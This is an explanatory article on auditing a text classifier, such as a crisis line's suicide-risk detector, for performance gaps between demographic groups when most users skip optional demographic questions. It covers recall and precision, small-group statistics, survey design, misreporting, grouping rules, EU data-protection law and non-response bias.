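# Checking a text classifier for performance gaps between demographic groups when few users disclose their demographics

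## What the audit measures and why the data run short

A text classifier is a model that assigns one or more labels to a piece of text. Crisis lines use classifiers to tag conversations by topic or to move urgent messages to the front of a queue, and online platforms use them to find abusive posts. The organisation that runs a classifier usually knows how well it works overall. *Medication-related suicide plans in children and adolescents* (2026) describes a classifier for Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, that detects whether a volunteer asked about a planned suicide method. The paper reports scores of 0.90 or more out of 1 on three standard measures. These scores are averages over everybody who wrote in, so they don't show whether the classifier works as well for a transgender teenager or a recent refugee as it does for the majority.

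To audit a classifier for performance gaps, the auditor divides users into subgroups by their answer, or combination of answers, to demographic questions and computes the same score for each subgroup. A performance gap is the difference in a stated score between a subgroup and a stated comparison group. The arithmetic is easy, but demographic questions are usually optional and most people skip them. *FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17% of users answered them at Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service for young people.

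### Reference labels and the four cells

The auditor sets aside conversations that the model never saw in training, and people label them by hand. Every score in the audit compares the classifier's output with these reference labels. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, describe agreement with human labels as the main test of language models in psychology. They put "ground truth" in quotation marks, which is a reasonable caution because human labels can be wrong. At Sahar, an Israeli crisis chat service, volunteers label a chat as suicide risk when the user directly voices thoughts of ending their life. To check those labels, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, had three clinical psychologists review 600 chats blind. Agreement was 0.731 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect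 agreement. That is good for a judgement of this kind, but it means that some of a classifier's apparent errors are errors in the label.

For a single label, each conversation lands in one of four cells, depending on what the human decided and what the classifier did. The four cells together make up the confusion matrix. Take an invented helpline, the example service, which has 100,000 labelled test conversations and a classifier that flags suicide risk:

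| | Reference label: risk | Reference label: no risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 true positives | 4,500 false positives | 12,500 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 false negatives | 85,500 true negatives | 87,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The 10,000 conversations in the left-hand column are the positives, the ones the classifier should have flagged. Their share of the total is the prevalence, here 10%. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of positives that the classifier flagged (8,000 out of 10,000, or 0.80). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are positives (8,000 out of 12,500, or 0.64). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.71 here and always lies closer to the lower of the two. The false positive rate is the share of the 90,000 negatives that the classifier flagged, here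 5%. Specificity is the share of negatives it did not flag, here 95%.

Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier. Suppose that only 5% of conversations in some subgroup are positives, while recall and the false positive rate stay as they are in the table. Out of 1,000 conversations, the classifier flags 40 of the 50 positives and 47 or 48 of the 950 negatives. Precision drops from 0.64 to about 0.46, and F1 drops to 0.58, even though the classifier handles each text as before. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case of this effect. The system screened 102,471 patient messages at an American telehealth company in one month, and 0.55% of them were crises. Every day that month, it correctly left at least 99.4% of the harmless messages unflagged, yet about a third of the messages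 it flagged were false alarms.

### What each error costs, and to whom

On a crisis line, a false positive takes up staff time with a message that did not need urgent attention, while a false negative leaves a person in danger waiting. Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one missed crisis, and the group settled on twenty. Before the system went live, the average response took more than nine hours; afterwards, the median time until a specialist reviewed a flagged message was around ten minutes. A crisis message that the classifier misses still reaches a human, but through the older, slower process. If recall is lower for one subgroup, its members in crisis more often get that slower response, so an auditor of such a system should compare recall first.

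Moderated platforms are more complicated. Wrongly removing a harmless post mostly harms its author, while missing abuse mostly harms readers, especially the person it targets. In *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) point out that an auditor can therefore compare demographic groups among authors, readers or targets, and that these are separate comparisons. The relevant gap is in the false positive rate for authors and in recall for targets.

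Bakalar and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious when interpreting a gap in recall. They imagine a doctor who treats every patient, male or female, whose risk of cancer is above 20%. A mistake does equal harm in either group, but more of the men who have cancer are in low-risk categories, so the doctor misses 43% of the cancers in men and 22% in women. They conclude that forcing these rates to be equal would leave at least one group worse off. Even if one rejects that conclusion, the example shows that a gap in recall is not proof that one group was held to a harsher standard. An audit should still report the gap, because the men with cancer do go untreated more often.

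### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal recall

Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the classifier gets right, which is 93.5% in the table. When positives are rare, most of the correct classifications are true negatives, so even a useless model can have high accuracy. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) presented machine-learning practitioners with an extreme example in which about 90% of comments are harmless, so a classifier that never flags anything is about 90% accurate but catches none of the toxic comments.

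A classifier can have the same accuracy in two groups but very different recall. Take 1,000 conversations from each of two subgroups, with 100 positives in each. In the first, the classifier catches 80 positives, misses 20 and raises 45 false alarms. In the second, it catches 50, misses 50 and raises 15 false alarms. Both subgroups have 65 errors and 93.5% accuracy, but recall is 0.80 in the first and 0.50 in the second. An auditor who compared only accuracy would report no gap. The published Kids Help Phone audit shows a similar pattern, with accuracy between 0.89 and 0.92 across subgroups and recall between 0.73 and 0.91, although some of the subgroups are tiny, which matters a good deal when interpreting the recall range.

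More refined summary scores do not remove the problem. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, gives the positives half the weight, but it can still hide large differences in recall. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025), which tested language models on 100 transcripts from a German youth helpline, reports two set-ups with the same balanced accuracy of 0.71 for the low-risk category. With worked examples in the prompt, recall was 0.50 and specificity 0.92. Without them, recall was 0.93 and specificity 0.49. Another common summary is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It measures how well the model ranks conversations, but users are affected by the model's results at the threshold the service sets. The Sahar model, for example, has an AUC of 0.847 but a recall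 of 48.4%.

Overall recall hides poor performance on small groups. If recall is 0.40 for a group that supplies 1% of the positives and 0.80 for everyone else, overall recall is 0.796. The auditor therefore has to compute the group's recall separately, which requires knowing which conversations belong to it.

### Who wrote the text and whom the text mentions

Much of the research on bias in text classifiers does not use writers' demographics, because it studies how classifiers treat the identities mentioned in a message, which are separate from the identity of the person who wrote it. A message that contains the word "gay" may come from a gay teenager, a worried parent or a bully. Most of what a gay teenager writes to a crisis line, about exams, sleep or a parent's drinking, contains no identity word.

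Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) set the pattern for tests built on identity words in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They studied a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, which gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had learned the association. They inserted identity terms into sentence templates, half of them toxic and half not, to produce 77,000 test sentences, and compared error rates between terms. They began by defining a model as biased if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. They narrowed this definition to comments *about* some groups, and then to comments containing particular identity terms, because information about authors and readers is often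 unavailable.

Two years later, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced the templates with real comments. Crowd workers read 450,000 of them and marked which genders, races and other identities each comment referred to. This catches phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss, and the labeled comments revealed more bias than the templates had. However, the comments are still grouped by the people they refer to, and nobody recorded who wrote them.

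Researchers still use this approach on newer models. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) added demographic markers to the texts in two mental-health datasets and checked whether the outputs of eight large language models changed. Good performance on the unmarked texts did not guarantee stable results on the marked ones. Fairness scores could also differ widely between the datasets, with GPT-4.1 scoring 0.65 out of 1 on one and 0.10 on the other. This method cleanly tests the effect of stating an identity in a message because everything else in the message stays fixed. For the same reason, it can't detect differences in how people from different groups write. For example, toxicity detectors have rated inoffensive greetings in African American English as toxic, and those greetings contained no identity term to vary.

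To find out whether a classifier works less well for some authors than for others, the auditor has to group texts by who wrote them. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, criticized earlier tests for not doing this and grouped tweets by attributes inferred from the authors' profiles. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, had better data: 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where users state their own gender and tag each post with their mood. They counted how often a classifier returned a positive emotion for a post that its author had tagged with a negative one, or the reverse. In all 18 pre-registered comparisons of overall sentiment, the error rate was significantly higher for men. None of the models received the author's gender, so a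 test that varied identity words would not have detected this gap.

They also examined human readers' errors on a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events. Readers guessed the emotion wrong for 27.8% of the men's texts and 23.6% of the women's. When the five readers of each text voted, the difference was similar but the evidence for it was weaker (P = 0.047). If readers like these supply the reference labels, the labels will contain their mistakes, and a classifier that misreads men's texts in the same way will appear to be right. An audit that compares groups of authors therefore needs to consider who labelled the texts as well as who wrote them.

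### From 100,000 conversations to ten

Grouping by author is where the data give out. At the example service 10% of conversations carry an answer to the demographic question, which leaves 10,000 of the original 100,000. The people behind them are the disclosers. Three of the subgroups among them look like this, if prevalence is 10% in each:

| Subgroup | Share of disclosers' conversations | Conversations | Positives | Effect on recall of one more miss |
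|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 7,500 | 750 | 0.13 percentage points |
| B | 5% | 500 | 50 | 2 percentage points |
| C | 1% | 100 | 10 | 10 percentage points |

Recall is computed only from the positives, and group C has just ten of them in a test set of 100,000 conversations. If the classifier missed one more, the group's recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.70, and a confidence interval around either figure would be very wide. Precision is hardly more reliable. If the classifier flags group C at the same rate as everyone else, the group's precision is computed from only twelve or thirteen flagged conversations.

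The number of positives in a subgroup equals conversations × disclosure rate × the group's share × prevalence. For group C that is 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 10. Low disclosure, the group's small share and low prevalence each reduce the count, and they call for different remedies.

*Few disclosers.* Of the shortages, low disclosure is the one a service can do the most about, by changing how it asks users for their demographics. But even if every user answered, group C would have only 100 positives. Users who disclose may also differ from those who don't, and collecting more conversations would not fix that.

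Some groups have too few members among the users who disclose their gender. TalkLife lets users choose "nonbinary" or write in a gender of their own. Smirnov and colleagues started from 6.6 million TalkLife posts but restricted their analysis to men and women because the other categories held too little data. At Sahar, only 147 of 17,564 chats lack a recorded gender, so nondisclosure is not what limits the data there.

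Few of the conversations from those members are positives. Only 16 of the 147 Sahar chats carry the suicide-risk label. Collecting more conversations helps, but slowly. The example service would need 7.5 million labelled conversations, at the present disclosure rate, to give group C the 750 positives that group A already has. The shortage is worse for rare labels, and a service that tags many topics will have several of them. If a label applies to 1% of conversations, the expected number of positives is five in group B and one in group C. With only one positive, the measured recall is either 0 or 1.

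## Asking for demographic data and defining the groups

A service decides when to ask users for demographic data, what to ask and which answers to offer, often years before anyone thinks of auditing a classifier. Those choices affect how many users answer and whether the people recorded in a group belong to it. When a group is very small, as refugees or non-binary users may be, a few dozen wrong answers can undermine an audit as much as a shortage of correct ones.

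Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, compare three ways to get demographic data: asking people, having staff label them from their texts or pictures, and inferring their attributes statistically. They expect self-reports to be the most accurate but also the sparsest, because many people withhold sensitive attributes unless they have an incentive to share them or believe in the purpose of the data collection.

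### When to ask

An intake form reaches everyone who contacts the service, including people who later break off the conversation. The Trevor Project, an American crisis service for LGBTQ young people, has such a form. But a person in danger then faces a questionnaire before they can talk to anyone, and a fifteen-year-old may not want to state their sexual orientation that early. Some users will skip the questions, and some may leave.

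A survey after the conversation doesn't delay help, and by then the user has some idea of whom they are dealing with. But it misses users who never reach the end, such as those who stop replying or whom the counsellor passes to the emergency services. On a crisis line, many of those conversations are positives. Suppose the example service asks at the end and gets answers in 10% of all conversations but only 5% of positives. It then has 500 positives with known demographics, including five from group C. If the rate among positives were also 10%, it would have 1,000, including ten from group C. The overall disclosure rate is the same in both cases, so the service should also compute the rate among positives.

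One compromise is to ask at intake only what the counsellor needs to know, and to ask the rest afterwards through a link that still works if the conversation breaks off. A service with returning users can also ask again on a later visit.

Timing also affects who sees the answers. If the answers appear at the top of the transcript, the people who assign the reference labels will read them, and a labeller who knows that the writer is a transgender boy may judge the same words differently. The service should hide the answers from labellers and check whether the classifier's input includes the form as well as the messages. If it does, the classifier has information about disclosers that it lacks for other users, and scores computed on disclosers may not apply to those users.

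### Which questions, and which answers

Users are more likely to abandon a longer form, so it should ask only for data that somebody plans to use. Gender and transgender status need separate questions. If a single-choice list offers "woman", "man" and "transgender", a transgender woman may pick "woman", and the auditor then can't tell that she is transgender. A common solution is to ask for current gender and for the sex recorded at birth, though some users will find the second question intrusive.

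For ethnicity, and often for sexual orientation, the service has to decide whether users can give one answer or several. A single answer puts each user in exactly one group, but a user with a Cree mother and a white father must leave out one background or tick "other". Allowing several answers records more, but the service must then decide who belongs to each group. Suppose that 100 users tick "Indigenous" and 60 of them also tick "white". If the group is everyone who ticked "Indigenous", it has 100 members. If it is only those who ticked nothing else, it has 40, and the other 60 go into a "multiple" category with people of unrelated backgrounds. When an audit is short of data, the first rule is usually better because it gives larger groups. Each group is then compared with everyone who did not tick its box, and the same user can appear in several groups.

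A free-text box lets people describe themselves in words the designers did not think of. Someone then has to sort the replies into categories using written rules, without seeing how the classifier performed on those users' conversations. Free text rarely produces groups large enough to score, as the TalkLife data showed, but the replies show when a category is missing from the list and help expose mistakes and jokes.

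"Unsure" is an accurate answer for many teenagers asked about their sexual orientation. Without it, some will skip the question and others will tick something that doesn't fit. It should be separate from "I don't understand the question", so that teenagers who are questioning their orientation aren't grouped with users who have weak English. "Prefer not to answer" lets people decline without embarrassment. A few users who would otherwise have picked a category may choose it instead, but they would have picked the category reluctantly. The option also distinguishes a refusal from an unfinished form.

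The database should therefore record whether each user never saw the question, skipped it, declined to answer, was unsure or answered. Suppose the example service showed its form in only 40,000 of its 100,000 conversations and got 10,000 answers. The disclosure rate is 10% across all conversations but 25% across those in which the user saw the form. Showing the form more often would then probably gain more answers than rewording it.

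The service also needs to record the date of each answer. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, notes that age changes predictably, gender changes unpredictably, and race usually doesn't change, although how people classify it depends on context. A user who gave one gender in January and another in June may have been correct both times. The simplest rule is to label each conversation with the user's answer closest to it in time.

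Finally, the form has to include a short explanation that the questions are optional, that the service uses the answers to check whether its software works equally well for everyone, who will see the answers, and that they don't affect the help a user gets. The last statement has to be true, so the classifier that orders the queue can't use the answers as input. An explanation may persuade some people to answer, but Andrus and Villeneuve point out that asking also makes people more aware of their privacy and more worried about what the data are for. A service can find out which effect is stronger by showing two versions of the text to random halves of its users and comparing how many answer.

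### How many users answer

Supportiv, an American service that puts people with similar problems into small moderated chat groups, makes its demographic questions optional. Its staff analysed two years of chats in *AI-Assisted Analysis of Sentiment Changes Among Repeat Users of Digital Peer Support*, by Sedaghati, Stetsenko and colleagues (2026). Of 8,084 users, they kept the 596 who had come back and who had expressed at least moderate distress in two or more sessions. Among these, 51.3% had given their age, 41.4% their race or ethnicity and 38.9% their gender. All 232 users in the gender figures were female or male, so an audit of these data could find out nothing about non-binary users. The answers on race and ethnicity were as follows:

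| Recorded answer | Users | Share of all 596 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 142 | 23.8% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 32 | 5.4% |
| Black or African American | 31 | 5.2% |
| Asian | 23 | 3.9% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 11 | 1.8% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 6 | 1.0% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 2 | 0.3% |
| No answer | 349 | 58.6% |

The counts add up to the 247 users who answered, so each user appears in only one category, and the counts don't show which users have several backgrounds. The groups are even smaller for rare labels. Only 34 of the 596 users discussed suicide, and 18 of them had given their race or ethnicity: 11 white users, 3 Black users, 2 Asian users and 2 in the four remaining categories combined. Even though two in five users of the service answer the question, an auditor checking a suicide-risk classifier for Black users would have only three who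 discussed suicide.

Rates at other services range from 17% of users at Kids Help Phone to about 99% of chats at Sahar, where the figure is for recorded gender. These figures don't show which way of asking works best, because the services differ in their users, their questions and what they count. Supportiv's figures are also only for repeat users, who may be more willing to answer than one-time users.

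### Wrong answers in a rare group

Suppose 10,000 users answer a question about a group to which 50 of them belong, and all 50 tick the right box. Of the other 9,950, half a percent, or about 50, tick the same box by mistake or as a joke. That is a very low error rate for an online form, but it means half the people recorded as members don't belong to the group. If the classifier's recall is 0.65 for true members and 0.85 for everyone else, recall in the recorded group is 0.75, so the auditor measures a gap of 0.10 instead of the true gap of 0.20.

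In general, if positives are equally common among true members and false ones, the recorded gap equals the true gap multiplied by the share of the recorded group who really belong to it. With the same error rate and the same true gap, the result depends heavily on the size of the group:

| True members among 10,000 | False members | Share who really belong | Recorded recall | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
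| 1,000 | 45 | 96% | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 50 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 50 | 17% | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The reverse error does much less harm. If ten of the 50 true members tick the wrong box, the recorded group gets smaller, but ten people among almost 10,000 barely change the comparison group's score.

Collecting more data does not solve this problem. With a hundred times as many users, the recorded recall in the third row would still be wrong at 0.75, and the auditor would be more confident in it.

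The 2021 census of England and Wales is probably the best-known case. The Office for National Statistics asked everyone aged 16 or over, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" About 45.7 million people answered, and 262,000 said no. If one respondent in 400 had misread the question, that would have produced about 114,000 false answers. About 118,000 of those who said no left the follow-up box for their gender identity blank, so nothing else they wrote confirms their answer, though a blank box doesn't prove a mistake. The sociologist Michael Biggs, in *Gender Identity in the 2021 Census of England and Wales* (2024), argued that many people had misunderstood the question. His main evidence was that people who spoke English poorly were several times as likely to be counted as transgender. Later that year the statistics office asked the regulator to withdraw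 the figures' accreditation, and the regulator agreed.

The pattern in the census is worse for an auditor than random error, which shrinks a gap but can't create one. Suppose the classifier's recall is 0.65 for users with weak English and 0.85 for everyone else, including transgender users. If half of the users recorded as transgender are people with weak English who misread the question, the measured recall for that group is 0.75. The auditor would then report a gap for transgender users that doesn't exist and miss the real gap for users with weak English.

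Some people give false answers as a joke. In a large American study of adolescents, nearly all the students who claimed on a school questionnaire to have an artificial limb turned out not to have one when interviewers visited them at home. In *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (2014), Joseph Robinson-Cimpian showed that such students make the differences between gay and straight students look larger than they are, because a teenager who falsely claims to be gay for fun may also falsely claim to take heroin. When he left out students who gave several improbable answers to unrelated questions, the estimated differences shrank.

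In a classifier audit, the outcome comes from labelled conversations rather than the demographic form, so people who give joke answers on the form need not inflate the gap. If they also send prank messages that labellers do not count as risk, recall is unchanged, but precision falls if the classifier flags those messages. If a teenager in real distress gives joke answers on the form, their conversation counts as a positive in the wrong group, which makes the measured gap smaller.

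Some answers in the Supportiv data may also be false. The users' median age was 41, but the mean was 50.2 and the standard deviation was 28.8 years, about the same as if ages were spread evenly from 0 to 100. That is strange for a service people reach through employers and health plans. Some users probably typed an impossible age or left a default value in place.

Plain wording and a "don't understand" option prevent some errors. When a user ticks a rare answer, the form can display it for confirmation. Afterwards, the auditor can flag improbable combinations of answers and compute the scores with and without those users, using rules written down beforehand. Discarding people merely for reporting several rare groups would be a mistake, since some people do belong to several. If a follow-up shows what share of the recorded group really belongs to it, the auditor can divide the recorded gap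 by that share, as long as the errors look random. In the example, this changes the gap from 0.10 back to 0.20 but also doubles the margin of error.

### Merging categories

Merging the three smallest Supportiv categories would create an "other" group of 19 users, made up of 11 American Indian or Alaska Native, six Pacific Islander and two Middle Eastern users. A score for this group would mostly reflect results for the American Indian or Alaska Native users and would give almost no information about the two Middle Eastern users.

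Merging groups can also hide a gap completely. Suppose that overall recall is 0.80, and the classifier catches 5 of the 10 positives in one small group and 34 of the 40 in another. The merged group's recall is 39 out of 50, or 0.78, which is close to the overall figure even though the classifier misses half of the positives in the first group. With only ten positives, that could be chance, but someone who saw only the merged figure would have no reason to investigate.

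The best argument for merging two groups is that the classifier would probably fail both for the same reason. For example, it might fail users from different countries because they all write in a second language. Small size alone doesn't give groups such a shared reason. Wang similarly says that multiracial people may fit with another racial category or stand alone, depending on the case, but that non-binary people by definition should not be merged with men or women. Some audits instead combine non-binary and transgender users. That is easier to defend if the concern is language about gender identity, but a transgender man and a non-binary user may have little in common when they write about their exams. The service should keep the original answers for as long as the law allows, so that auditors can separate the groups again in a later audit with more data.

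The auditor has to settle on the groups before seeing any scores. There are 203 ways to divide Supportiv's six non-white categories into groups, from keeping all six apart to merging them all. An auditor who could see the scores first would almost certainly find one division with no visible gap and another with an alarming one. Even an honest auditor could choose a misleading division, because it is natural to question whether a group is too small to stand alone only when its score looks odd.

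The grouping rule can depend on counts, because these are known without running the classifier. An auditor might decide that any category with fewer than a stated number of positives joins a named larger category, and that a category with no sensible partner gets a row with its count and no score. It is enough to put this rule in a dated document and leave a copy with someone outside the team. If the auditor thinks of another grouping after seeing the scores, they can report that too, labelled as an idea that came from the data. They can decide separately, at the reporting stage, how small a group can be before publishing its numbers exposes individuals.

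### Overlapping identities

Each user has a gender, an orientation and an ethnicity, and scores computed for one of these at a time can miss a gap between groups defined by a combination of them. Suppose there are equal numbers of positives from white women, white men, Black women and Black men, and recall is 0.90 for white women and Black men but 0.70 for white men and Black women. Recall is then 0.80 for women, for men, for white users and for Black users, so an auditor who checked gender and ethnicity separately would find no gap.

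Checking every combination isn't feasible with sparse data. Five genders, five orientations and seven ethnic categories make 175 combinations. The example service has 1,000 positives with known demographics, an average of fewer than six per combination, and most combinations would have none. Wang calls this the "exploding subgroup" problem and argues that it is serious mainly in the abstract, because the purpose of an audit narrows the choice of groups. She gives the example of Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the idea of intersectionality and needed only four groups, Black and white men and women, to make her point.

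An auditor can do the same by naming two or three combinations in advance, with a reason for each. For example, staff at a youth line may know that LGBTQ users from a certain religious community describe danger in ways outsiders misread. This approach can miss a problem that no one has thought of, but an exhaustive search would not reliably find that problem either if the combination had five positives.

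### What the law requires

The two most important laws in the European Union are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits collecting or otherwise processing "special categories" of personal data unless a listed exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health data, and sex life or sexual orientation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Age and gender are not on the list, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to them. But an answer revealing that someone is transgender may also reveal something about their health, so a careful service will give it the stronger protection. Conversations with a crisis line usually contain health data too, so the service needs an exception to process them, regardless of what its form asks.

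One exception is explicit consent. Another, Article 9(2)(g), covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest on the basis of a law. The AI Act originally supplied such a law for bias checks, but only for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of all other AI systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A helpline that bought its classifier from a supplier can therefore now rely on Article 4a, whether or not the classifier counts as high-risk.

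The European Commission had proposed to allow such processing where it was "necessary". In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the standard of strict necessity, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text requires strict necessity. For systems that are not high-risk, and for organisations that only use a high-risk system, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Bias that causes a classifier to miss suicide risk would seem to qualify easily, but bias in a classifier that sorts feedback by topic might not. The article permits the processing but does not require anyone to check for bias.

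Anyone who uses this permission has to meet six conditions, and some of them are awkward for an audit of small groups:

| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for the audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | The service has to explain why, for example, test sentences with identity words are not enough |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Names and phone numbers come off, and the marketing team can't query the table |
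| Strict, documented access for authorised people only | The service keeps a list of who may see the answers and a log of who did |
| No transmission to other parties, and no access by them | Sharing the answers with a university is difficult |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | The service can't keep the answers indefinitely |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | The service records its reasoning |

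A service that audits how its classifier treats authors can make a good case that it meets the first condition, because test sentences can't substitute for its users' real writing. The deletion rule is harder to meet, since a small group may take several years to produce enough data for a reliable score. The service should therefore set a retention period long enough for the planned audit and record the reason for it. If outside researchers will handle the answers, explicit consent that names them is probably the safer basis.

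The GDPR may also change. The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from the Digital Omnibus on AI, would amend it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the camps there were far apart in early October. The existing GDPR applies until the two sides agree.

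### Consent, minors and storage

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and users must be able to withdraw it. A crisis line can't make help depend on an answer, and a person in acute danger is in a poor position to assess a privacy notice, which is another reason to ask later. Explicit consent also needs its own clear statement. Supportiv's users must accept terms and a privacy policy that permit research with their anonymous data before they can join a chat. For European users, this general acceptance would probably not count as explicit consent to the use of their ethnicity. A service that relies on Article 4a does not need explicit consent, but it still has to tell users what it does with their answers, and the questions should stay optional.

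Under the GDPR, a child can consent alone to an online service using their data from the age of 16, which member states can lower to 13. A helpline can't rely on parental consent, because a child who has not come out at home can't ask a parent for permission to disclose that they are gay. The GDPR's preamble states that preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child should not need parental consent. It is less clear whether this also covers a questionnaire for auditing software, so a youth service should get legal advice before it asks. It should also word the questions so that its youngest users can understand them, and keep the answers out of anything a parent might see, such as a shared account page.

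Supportiv describes its data as anonymous from the outset, yet Sedaghati and colleagues could link returning users by features such as browser and screen resolution, and infer their city from shortened IP addresses. The GDPR's definition of personal data includes online identifiers and location data, so a European regulator might well treat such records as personal. The audit requires the service to connect users' answers on the form to their conversations, so the form should not promise anonymity.

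The service can limit who sees users' demographic answers alongside their conversations. It can store the answers in a separate database under a random code, and let only one or two named people match the codes. Labellers then see the texts without the demographic answers. The analyst doesn't need the texts, because every score in the audit can be computed from the user's group, the reference label and whether the classifier flagged the conversation. Somebody needs to see both the texts and the demographics only if the analyst finds a gap, to read the missed conversations and work out what went wrong. The service can approve and log that access case by case.

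## How users who answer differ from users who do not

Most users of a crisis line will leave the demographic form blank, however good it is, so the auditor measures the classifier on disclosers and hopes the result holds for everyone. Suppose a group has 1,000 positives, and recall is 0.85 on the 100 from disclosers and 0.70 on the other 900. The group's true recall is 0.715, but the auditor sees only the 0.85. If the service collects ten times as many conversations, the auditor will have 1,000 positives from disclosers, and the estimate will settle even closer to 0.85. This error is called non-response bias, and it arises when disclosers differ from non-disclosers in what the audit measures.

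### Why answers are missing

Statisticians distinguish three types of missing data. Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance of getting one does not depend on the user or the conversation. This would be true if a helpline asked a randomly chosen tenth of its users for their demographics and all of them answered.

Answers are *missing at random given observed data* if the chance that a user answers varies, but only with things the service has recorded for everyone, such as the length of the conversation or the reference label. The name is misleading because the answers are missing at random only among conversations that look alike in the records. For example, a user in acute danger may leave before the survey. That missing answer fits this type if the label records the danger and users with the same label are equally likely to leave.

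Answers are *missing not at random* if the chance that a user doesn't answer depends on the missing answer itself or on something else the service did not record. A gay teenager whose parents read his phone may skip the question on orientation because his answer would be "gay". Answers from users in acute danger are also missing not at random if the most desperate users leave first and the service labels them all "risk" without recording how desperate each one is.

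The auditor can't tell directly from these types which scores are wrong. Recall for a group is unbiased if, among that group's positives, the classifier catches the same share of disclosers' conversations as of non-disclosers'. This can be true even when disclosure is far from random. Suppose again that the example service gets answers in 10% of conversations overall but in only 5% of positives, and that nothing else affects who answers. Recall among disclosers is still 0.80, because every positive had the same chance of being in the sample. But positives make up only 5% of disclosers' conversations instead of 10%, and that lower prevalence alone cuts precision from 0.64 to 0.46.

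If gay users answer half as often as straight users for reasons unrelated to what they write, the auditor will underestimate how many gay users there are but will still estimate recall for them correctly. The recall estimate can be wrong when the reason for not answering also affects the text. For example, a teenager who is out may answer the question and write openly about a boyfriend and a suicide plan, while one who is hiding may skip the question and write in hints that the classifier misses.

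### Comparing disclosers with non-disclosers

The auditor doesn't know the non-disclosers' demographics but knows almost everything else about their conversations. Crisis Text Line (2023) reported that its counselors tag the issues in about 95% of conversations, while about 20% of texters complete the demographic survey. In a labelled test set, every conversation has a reference label and a classifier output, so the auditor can compare disclosers with non-disclosers on recall, precision, prevalence, label mix and conversation length.

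Suppose the classifier at the example service catches 848 of the disclosers' 1,000 positives and 7,152 of the non-disclosers' 9,000. Recall is 0.85 for disclosers and 0.79 for non-disclosers, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.08. An audit restricted to disclosers would overstate the classifier's recall. In the published Kids Help Phone figures, recall is 0.81 overall but 0.85 to 0.87 in most of the groups that answered, which may reflect a similar gap. Obadinma and colleagues warn that respondents don't fully represent the service's users.

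Disclosers and non-disclosers can differ in overall recall even when the recall measured for each group is accurate. For example, if women answer more often than men and the classifier has higher recall for women, disclosers will have higher overall recall than non-disclosers. Overall recall can also be equal when the group scores are biased, because recall may be lower for non-disclosers in one group and higher in another, and these differences can cancel out.

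Analysts often compare features such as length using the standardised difference, the difference between two means divided by the typical standard deviation. Unlike statistical significance, it doesn't grow with the sample size, and many analysts treat anything above 0.1 or 0.2 as worth attention. Gallo, Pisani and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic-Based Methods for Understanding Survey Response Vs Non-Response*, compared the messages of Crisis Text Line users who did and did not answer a survey offered after 251,260 conversations. For positive emotion words, they report means of 93 for responders and 129 for non-responders, with standard deviations of 77 and 83, which gives a standardised difference of about 0.45. But they write in the text that responders used more of these words, so we can safely conclude only that the two groups wrote differently.

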